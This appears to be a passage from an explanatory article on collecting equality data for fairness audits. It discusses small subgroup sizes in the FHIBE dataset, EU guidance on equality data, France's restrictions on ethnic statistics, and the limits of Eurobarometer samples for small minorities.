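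FHIBE has the same problem despite its budget. Its images fall into 1,234 groups when divided by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images per group. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the groups that software served best and worst, they left out any with fewer than ten people. Andrus and Villeneuve, like Wang, recommend qualitative research as well. Interviews with 20 rejected applicants cannot establish a rate, but they might show that an online test did not work with a screen reader.

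### What the EU advises

For years, the EU has encouraged its members to collect more of this data, mainly for official statistics and policy. According to the European Commission's *Equality data* page, a group of national experts, supported by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, has worked on equality data since 2018. It produced non-binding guidelines and a checklist that year, guidance on data about racial or ethnic origin in 2021, and guidance on data about LGBTIQ equality in 2023. All of this advice is for member states, and it does not give companies permission to ask their applicants for such data.

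Progress has been slow. The expert group began by listing what was missing. FRA's *Compendium of Practices on Equality Data* mentions a lack of coordination and insufficient resources. The *Guidance note on the collection and use of equality data* from EURoma, a network that works on Roma inclusion, states that few EU countries have adequate systems for uncovering inequality by racial or ethnic origin.

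Some governments choose not to collect such data. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not be based on ethnic origin or race. A statistics office that does not record ethnicity cannot link it to job applications, so the method that worked for Dutch student grants is not possible everywhere.

In its anti-racism strategy for 2026 to 2030, the Commission promises to help improve equality data, but "in line with national legislative frameworks", as Eunews (2026) reports. That wording lets countries that avoid the data continue to do so. In *Nueva Estrategia contra el Racismo 2026–2030*, the Spanish Roma foundation FSG welcomes the strategy's section on equality data and a new Eurobarometer survey on discrimination in 2027. Eurobarometer surveys usually interview about 1,000 people in each country. Unless the organisers add interviews, a minority that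 makes up 2% of a country's population will again be represented by about 20 people.
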